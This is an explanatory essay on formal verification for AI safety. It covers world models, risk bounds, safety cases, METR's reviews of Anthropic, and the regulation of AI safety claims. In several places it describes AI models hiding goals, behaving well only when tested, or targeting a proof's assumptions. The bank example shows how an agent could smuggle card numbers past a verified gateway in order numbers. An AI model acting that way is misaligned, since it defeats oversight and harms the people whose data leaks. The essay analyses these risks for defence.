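1. Assume that the water is at most 9 metres deep at the start of some hour.
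2. If it is at most 8 metres deep, it cannot rise above 9 during the hour, even with the gate shut.
3. If it is between 8 and 9 metres deep, the gate is open, so the water falls by at least 1 metre.

Either way, the water is still at most 9 metres deep when the next hour begins. So if it starts below 9 metres, it never reaches the top of the dam. The proof covers every pattern of rain within the limit and every decision the AI might make. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a strength of their approach, because nobody needs to understand how the AI works.

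The world model in this example sets an upper limit on how much water can arrive, without predicting the weather, and the verifier has to allow for every amount up to that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a powerful AI system. The world model would list everything a person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of it. But the longer the list, the less an AI system can do without violating the specification. For example, if a chatbot's world model allows for users misusing any answer, the chatbot can satisfy a safety specification only by never answering.

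Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains untested. For a formal proof they accept level 9, which does not require anyone to read the proof, because people need to understand only the checker.

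### What testing leaves open

Developers currently rely on testing, including attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

Showing that a risk is small also takes a lot of testing. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a human to intervene, and infers that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Like seL4's 15 years without a known defect, this record is weak evidence. Testers would need about three million miles without an intervention to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is that low. The result would apply only as long as conditions stayed the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they were used to self-driving cars.

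AI systems could make this problem worse in two ways. Widespread use of powerful AI will create situations that no test included, and a system that could tell when people were testing it might behave well only then. A valid proof avoids the second problem because it covers all the behaviour the world model allows, whether or not anyone is testing the system.

### When the world model is wrong

A proof says nothing about situations outside the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk of harm is one in a million if the model's assumptions hold, and experts put the chance that some assumption is false at one in a hundred. Harm can occur either with the assumptions intact or after one of them has failed, so

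P(harm) ≤ P(harm given the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption fails)

= 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1 per cent. The second term is 10,000 times as large as the first. If mathematicians improved the proof until the first term was zero, the limit would fall only from 1.0001 to 1 per cent. Halving the chance of a false assumption would cut it almost in half.

This is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower, because a false assumption does not always lead to harm. If a storm raised the reservoir by 1.1 metres per hour, the water would reach 9.1 metres at most and the dam would hold. Engineers can reduce the risk by leaving margins like this, and Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be pessimistic where possible. Such a margin would not protect against a jammed gate, because the whole proof depends on the gate opening.

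The chance of a failed assumption also grows with time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a year of 8,760 hours, this lower bound is about 99 per cent if ε is one in a million per hour, but only about 42 per cent if ε is one in 10,000.

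For a reservoir, engineers can estimate ε from rainfall records and the history of similar gates. They can't do this if somebody is trying to make an assumption fail. An attacker who learns that the proof relies on the gate will target it, and past breakdowns don't show how often that will succeed. A capable AI system pursuing a goal that conflicts with the specification might also target the proof's assumptions, so the figure of one in a hundred is hardest to justify for the systems people worry about most.

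### Why there is no general test for safety

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* why Alan Turing's work on computability does not rule out every proof of safety.

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete the user's files. If such a tool existed, we could take any program M that leaves the files alone and write a new program that runs M, then deletes the files if M finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so the tool could determine whether any such M finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general.

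The argument applies only to a single tool that has to work for every program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, just as they can prove particular theorems although no algorithm can decide all of mathematics. The proof about the reservoir, for example, uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out the harmful outcome. An invariant lets a short proof cover infinitely many steps.

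Kang and Kim also show that better AI does not remove the limit. A tool might use an AI model to suggest inputs that could make a program misbehave, and stop after a number of attempts that it can calculate in advance. However good the model is, there will be infinitely many unsafe programs for which the tool stops without finding one. Real computers have finite memories, so in principle somebody could check every state a computer can be in, but 300 bits of memory already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

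A defender has to rule out every input that would let an attack succeed, because an attacker needs to find only one. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that they can prove it safe, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. But AI companies mostly train their models first and then test them.

### From computer code to the human body

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch several applications of their approach. The table lists four of them and what the specification and world model for each would have to contain.

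| Task for the AI system | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | The two programs do the same thing, and the new one lacks certain security flaws | Which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do |
| Managing a data centre | Computing power goes only to authorized users, within legal limits | The hardware and the barriers between users |
| Driving a car | A ranked set of rules for safe and lawful driving | Roads, weather, other vehicles, and people's aims |
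| Diagnosing disease | Precise diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and its environment |

The first two tasks take place almost entirely inside computers, which people designed to follow exact rules. The car has to deal with weather and pedestrians, so parts of its world model would come from data. For the last row, nobody has a model of the human body from which a verifier could deduce that a treatment will work, and "precise diagnosis" is more a goal than a plan.

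### Proofs about the software and hardware around a model

Claims about ordinary software are the most tractable, and AI has made them much easier to prove. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in open-source libraries by running them on enormous numbers of generated inputs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 such libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

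EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 places where the project feeds test data into a library. For any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The guarantee has the same three parts as the one for the reservoir. The specification rules out crashes and similar errors but doesn't require a correct answer. The world model describes a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and servers use other kinds of processor, and the proofs don't directly cover code compiled for those.

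Software like this surrounds every AI model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to prove the correctness of the programs that pass people's questions to a language model and return its answers. One graphics processor often handles questions from many customers at once, so a bug in these programs could expose one customer's data to another. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is funding the project, wrote in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it.

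RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centers designed to keep the most capable governments from stealing a trained model. They would use devices that let data travel in only one direction, and formally verified rules for communication between their separate parts. Operators would have to accept limited outside connections and software they cannot freely change.

Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, wants designers to prove that adversaries of a specified kind cannot break specified protections, such as the secrecy of a cryptographic key. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar near-term goals, including DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places, stop after a set time or respond to a remote off switch. The remote off switch is close to the "guaranteed off switch" that most voters wanted in the AI Policy Institute's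 survey. But a proof about a chip's off switch covers only that chip, and somebody could copy the AI model, which is a file, to a different chip. The proof also does not cover an attacker with better equipment than it allowed for.

All these claims leave out the model's own behaviour. A verified server delivers dangerous advice as reliably as it delivers good advice.

### Proofs about small neural networks

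A neural network is a mathematical function, so people can also prove things about what it does. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It calculates

a = max(0, x − y), b = max(0, y − x), output = a + b.

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A simple method, interval bound propagation, works through the network and tracks the range of each number. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim.

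The method doesn't use the fact that a and b can never both be positive. A better verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, then b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If y is larger, then a is 0 and the output is again at most 1, which proves the claim. But each such unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 of them could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools get tighter ranges by tracking how the numbers depend on one another, and split into cases only when necessary. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024. The networks in that competition are far smaller than today's language models.

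*TorchLean* (2026) brings these methods into Lean. A fast, unverified program can calculate the ranges, and Lean then checks them. The system can also represent the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which matters because a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the network that actually runs. In the usual format for decimals, a computer's answer to 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3. *TorchLean* marks where a calculation passes from Lean to software that runs on graphics processors, so people can see what they still have to trust.

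The usual specification for an image classifier is that small changes to an image do not affect the classifier's answer. A verifier might prove that a network still recognizes the stop sign in a particular photograph when any of the pixels become up to 1 per cent lighter or darker. This specification relates the network's inputs to its outputs and needs no world model. It also leaves out most of what a driver cares about, such as whether the network will recognize a stop sign covered in snow. No formula defines every image of a stop sign, so nobody can completely state the requirement that the network recognize them all.

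One way around this is to specify the behavior of the whole vehicle. It may be impossible to define what counts as recognizing a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision. They can then prove that the car brakes in time if the network detects the pedestrian from far enough away. The proof still depends on the network, but engineers now know that they have to measure how far away it detects pedestrians.

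### A chatbot that never gives harmful advice

A language model used by millions of people has no clear task from which to derive a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss how one might specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the world model would need to include much of human life. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but nobody can yet read its beliefs reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

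If developers instead specify something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm, an AI system that optimizes hard for this substitute tends to find cases where a good score doesn't mean that harm was avoided. For example, a factory that pays workers by the number of nails they make gets tiny nails. The more capable the system, the more accurate its specification has to be.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also have to define what they want, and that AI can help people write better specifications. For example, AI could look for situations in which two proposed definitions of harm lead to different judgments and ask people which they prefer. This would be useful and resembles how mathematicians test a new definition in Lean against familiar facts, though mathematicians mostly agree on those facts.

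The other main objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) compares the proposal with the computer models that engineers use to estimate the strength of buildings and bridges. Those models are useful approximations, but Dickson thinks strong proofs about what will happen in the world would be a large further step. Dickson also argues that the most frightening threats, such as an engineered virus, involve processes too complex to model and starting conditions that nobody can measure. Part of this is accepted in the proposal, which says that a verifier with a perfect theory of physics still could not determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on details of human cells that people have to discover by observation.

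Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, which suggests that such models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

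The first reply is correct, but it may leave a guarantee too weak to be useful. The second seems least convincing to me. An AI can make a plan knowing only one route that works, but a proof of safety has to cover every route to disaster. The AI's picture of the world might also take a form that no person could check. The third reply gives a good reason to write assumptions down, since people can then criticize and monitor them, but no reason to think they are true.

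Supporters of the proposal also expected AI to make proofs much easier. In a comment on Dickson's essay, one supporter reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" to uses in safety. The experts were right about the theorems, but so far the growth in proofs has been limited to software and other subjects with exact definitions. Making proofs easier reduces the first term of the risk bound, but for a chatbot the second term is much larger.

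### What researchers and funders now expect

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has influenced official research plans. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites it in a section on "guaranteed safety by design", which recommends turning what a neural network has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from verified parts. The section acknowledges that accurate world models "remain challenging to construct".

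Security specialists have a narrower use for formal verification in mind. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the areas where progress would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states came first, and formal verification came ninth. They wanted provable barriers against specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission. The group was small, and one of the paper's authors co-founded a company that could profit from the recommendation about formal verification. Still, ninth on a long list seems about right for a method that works well on a few kinds of problem.

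The largest test of the proposal so far is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas like power grids under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

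In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's plan to train specialized AI models to write proofs and world models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have these skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the teams applying for the money would be chosen. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools that help people and AI systems write, store and check proofs.

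ARIA later cancelled a planned round of funding for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency did so because events had disproved the theory that developers might not release the most dangerous models openly. On that theory, the programme had hoped to show developers a safer way of offering AI than a general chatbot. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, took over as director.

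In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with software that attackers cannot easily break. A precedent is HACMS, an American military project in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines such as a helicopter. The programme's later goals still include power grids and medical devices.

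With these changes, the programme has moved from the claims that matter most for advanced AI towards those that people can already prove. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI. The changes do not show that the original idea was wrong, because nobody has yet built the kind of gatekeeper it described and found that it failed. But it would now be unreasonable to expect the programme to prove anything about a frontier model's behaviour in society before it ends in late 2027.

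Gatekeepers also have a weakness that more funding would not remove. As Kang and Kim observe, a monitor blocks only what passes through it. The reservoir's gatekeeper works because the AI can affect the water only through the gate. An AI system that writes software, sends messages and persuades people has far more ways to affect the world, and somebody would have to show that they all pass through the gatekeeper.

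Ammann's plan also pays for research on a problem outside the mathematics. A regulator or customer who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system actually in use. Companies may want to provide that assurance without revealing their secrets, and the people affected by a system may want a say in which risks its specification allows.

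## Who would have to check AI safety claims, and under what rules

For now, a regulator or customer who asks an AI company for evidence of safety will get test results rather than a proof. The company summarizes its tests of a new model in a system card. Some companies also write risk reports, which argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would help cause a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible".

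Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. The company bases this claim on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, and thinks each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are stronger evidence if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. But if models can hide their goals from testers, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models may mislead, just as one shared bug can make two proof checkers accept an invalid proof.

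A report like this is close to a safety case, a kind of document that operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and explains why the evidence for each is good enough. The paper lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, so a proof would support only one branch of the argument.

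### A safety case with one proved step

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent for office work. The agent can read customers' records and order supplies from outside firms. The bank claims the agent will never send customers' data outside the bank. All outgoing messages go through a gateway, a small program that forwards a message only if it is addressed to an approved supplier and contains nothing but a product code, a quantity and an eight-digit order number.

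| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can send messages out only through the gateway | Network plans and attempted break-ins | Unproved premise |
| The gateway's code forwards only orders in the approved format to approved suppliers | Machine-checked proof | Proved |
| The gateway in use is running the code in the proof | Comparison of digital fingerprints | Unproved premise |
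| An order in the approved format cannot carry customers' data | Expert review | Unproved premise |
| The agent cannot persuade an employee to send the data | Trials with employees | Unproved premise |

The premise about the format is false, because a payment card number usually has 16 digits and the agent could split one across the order numbers of two ordinary orders. The gateway would forward both, and the theorem would still be true. The bank could fix this by having the gateway choose the order numbers and proving that it does. But the agent could still leak a digit at a time by ordering seven boxes of pens instead of six, so somebody has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

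### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation that such cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause an accident. A team defending the bank's order format might collect thousands of harmless orders, while a team told to steal a card number would probably think of the order numbers quickly. Leveson also complained that hardly anyone had measured whether safety cases reduce accidents.

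The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" so that authors would think about what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, goes further by requiring authors to write down and answer every reason for doubt they can find. Defenders of safety cases can reply that inspectors with a checklist are prone to confirmation bias too. These are good reasons to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, but they don't supply the measurements that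 Leveson says are missing.

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the theorem to be true, so a machine-checked proof removes that bias from the step it covers. The bias can still affect the choice of what to prove, and a company has an obvious reason to choose something easy.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can look for what the authors missed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and asked only for minor changes.

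The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less confident in the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not sure that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for it.

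The report's internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had only the public report could not have known that they were rating the monitoring too highly.

In November METR published a study, for which it had much more access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR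 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A proof checker would accept that 1.97 is less than 2, but readers needed to know how close the estimate was to 2.

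### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law does not require any official to examine or approve a model before release.

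*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, defends the design of California's SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. AI changes so quickly that strict rules could entrench the wrong policies, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and requires them to disclose what they find, so that public bodies can check it. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the state gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

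A federal law could override these state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have done so. The bill would have overridden so much that, in Mowshowitz's view, passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

The EU AI Act is more specific about evidence. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable, and they normally have independent evaluators test the model too. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

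Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but only when companies cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the absence of "safety-proof evidence" before release. The latter seems to mean evidence of safety in general rather than mathematical proof. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release, or any action when public and company assessments differ. It also wants legal powers to inspect models and stop their release.

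None of these regimes gives regulatory credit for a formal proof. A developer in California could include one in its risk assessment, but doing so would not exempt the developer from any duty. The European code's possible safety measures include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, but Article 55 still requires adversarial testing. AI has no equivalent of the aviation supplement that sets out when a proof can replace a test.

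### Claims that tests cannot support

Testing also has a limit that the laws don't address. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and that behavioural tests cannot provide it. A model that hides an objective during testing gives the same answers as a model without one.

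Suppose that before testing there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. If the tests would expose a hidden objective half the time, then the chance that a model has one after passing is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053,

or about 5 per cent. If the model can recognize every test and behave well in it, the chance stays at 10 per cent no matter how many tests it passes.

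Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. They cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal numbers, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, checking 100,000 answers would produce 95 to 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Outside evaluators also rarely get the access needed to use such probes.

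Their criticism of SB 53 is partly wrong. They say it dropped the civil penalties in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but SB 53 has penalties of its own. They are right on their main point, that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's outside verification. They accept that ordinary tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as how well a model performs under particular changes to its input. A proof about the bank's gateway holds whether or not the agent has a hidden objective.

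### Who writes the specification

As with theorems, it is safer if people other than the proof's author settle the specification first. The bank and its regulator could agree on the format rule and publish it, so that outsiders could look for an order that obeys the rule but still leaks data. The software supplier would start its proof only after that.

AI companies mostly set their own standards. In the August report, Anthropic both assessed its models' risks and described changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons for the changes, but outsiders have more reason to trust a threshold that the company cannot change by itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

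Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns against starting with verification in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The paper argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring the risk. On this view, researchers first need to produce and publish much more concrete evidence. That seems right for a claim such as "this model will not try to escape human control", but it doesn't apply to the bank's gateway, which engineers could specify this week.

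### Who may inspect the model and the proof

To publish a proof about its software, a company would have to reveal a good deal about the code. It could show the proof to a regulator instead, but the public would then have to trust the regulator and trust that the company had shown the regulator the right version.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes a way to make some checks public without releasing the model. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, points out that nobody outside an AI company can confirm that the model in a safety report is the one customers use, or that the published test record is complete. The proposal has three steps:

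1. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of each version of the model that it puts into use.
2. It runs the safety tests inside a sealed part of a computer that produces a signed, unalterable record of everything that happened.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party, who releases it on a date or condition set in advance, such as when public models have become more dangerous by every measure the company tracks.

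Anyone could then run the tests again and compare the results. Until then, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the model with the published fingerprint gave particular answers, without revealing the model. Tang's scheme also requires the model to give exactly the same answer each time. This takes some care, because rounding can make a computer's answer depend on the order in which it adds numbers.

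This would expose a company that tested one model and sold another, or left bad results out of its report. It would not reveal that the tests were too easy. Most people could rerun the tests only after newer models had replaced the one tested, so the main benefit would be to deter cheating. The bank's customers could use the same fingerprints to confirm that the proof is about the gateway in use, but only if they trust the computer that reports the fingerprint.

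### Who is paid to find faults

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it.

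METR's reviews suggest that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. In May, before the October criticism, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automating research. But Anthropic did not have to act on either review, and Gyges is right that a bank supervisor has more power. Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge them too, but a company can easily prevent this, as the November redactions show.

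Independent evaluators are hard to find in such a small field. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A regulator could reduce conflicts of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the company, much as the Swiss government now commissions most examinations of its online voting system.

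For a formal claim, a regulator could also offer a reward to anyone who finds a fault. The bank's regulator might pay anyone who gets an order containing part of a card number through the gateway. Such an entry would be easy to judge, because the gateway either forwards the order or does not. An entry claiming to show that a chatbot's advice was harmful would be much harder to judge.

### What an update does to a certificate

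A certificate for a fixed version suits AI products badly because they often depend on another company's model. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model may change without the product's owner having any control over it. Cancelling the whole certificate after every change would be impractical, and ignoring changes would make it meaningless. A safety case shows which steps each change affects, so checkers could review only those steps again.

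| Change at the bank | What still holds | What somebody has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company updates the agent | The proof about the gateway | Whether the new agent is better at hiding data in orders or persuading employees |
| A programmer edits the gateway | The evidence about employees | The proof, on the new code, and the fingerprint of the running program |
| The bank adds a delivery note to its orders | The evidence about the network | The specification, the proof, and whether a note can carry customers' data |

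When someone proposes a change, software can automatically rerun the proof and block the change if the proof fails. People usually take longer to renew the other evidence, so a certificate should give each premise that relies on it an expiry date.

The European code comes closest to such a rule. It requires developers to state the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and to update their report if something seriously undermines that justification, such as a new ability or a serious incident. Developers still decide for themselves, at least at first, whether that has happened.

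### Who is liable

If the agent leaks card numbers in its orders, the firm that proved the gateway correct can reply that its theorem is true. The AI company can point to a contract that makes the bank responsible for how it uses the agent. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticizes such arrangements in Britain. It objects that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, because those businesses often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

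The penalties in SB 53 would go to the state, so injured people would have to sue under other laws. In the EU, revised product liability rules are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects, including those caused by updates under the manufacturer's control. A court would still have to decide whether a product with a correct proof but a bad specification was defective. It should have little trouble finding a gateway defective if it lets card numbers out, even if the output satisfies the gateway's format rule.

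A safety case could help by naming who is responsible for each premise. The supplier would be responsible for the format rule, the bank for its network and employees, and the AI company for telling the bank before changing the agent. A regulator should be wary of protecting companies from lawsuits in return for a proof, because that would reward them for proving whatever is easiest to prove.

### Narrow proofs and broad promises

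The bank's marketing department might describe the agent as "mathematically proven to keep your data safe", and few customers would realize that the theorem is about the format of supply orders. Seth and Sankarapu describe the same risk with tests, where people take a model's good behaviour under examination as evidence of how it would behave unexamined. The risk may be greater with proofs, because "proved" sounds final and no failed test will contradict the theorem. A company could also spend its safety budget on the claims it can prove and neglect the more dangerous ones it can't.

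Some proofs still deserve credit, since the gateway does stop the agent from emailing the customer database to a stranger. A regulator could limit the credit to the step that the proof covers and keep the tests for every other step. It could also require any advertisement that mentions the proof to state the theorem in ordinary words and list its unproved premises. The bank would then have to tell its customers that the gateway forwards only supply orders, and that no proof rules out a card number inside an order.
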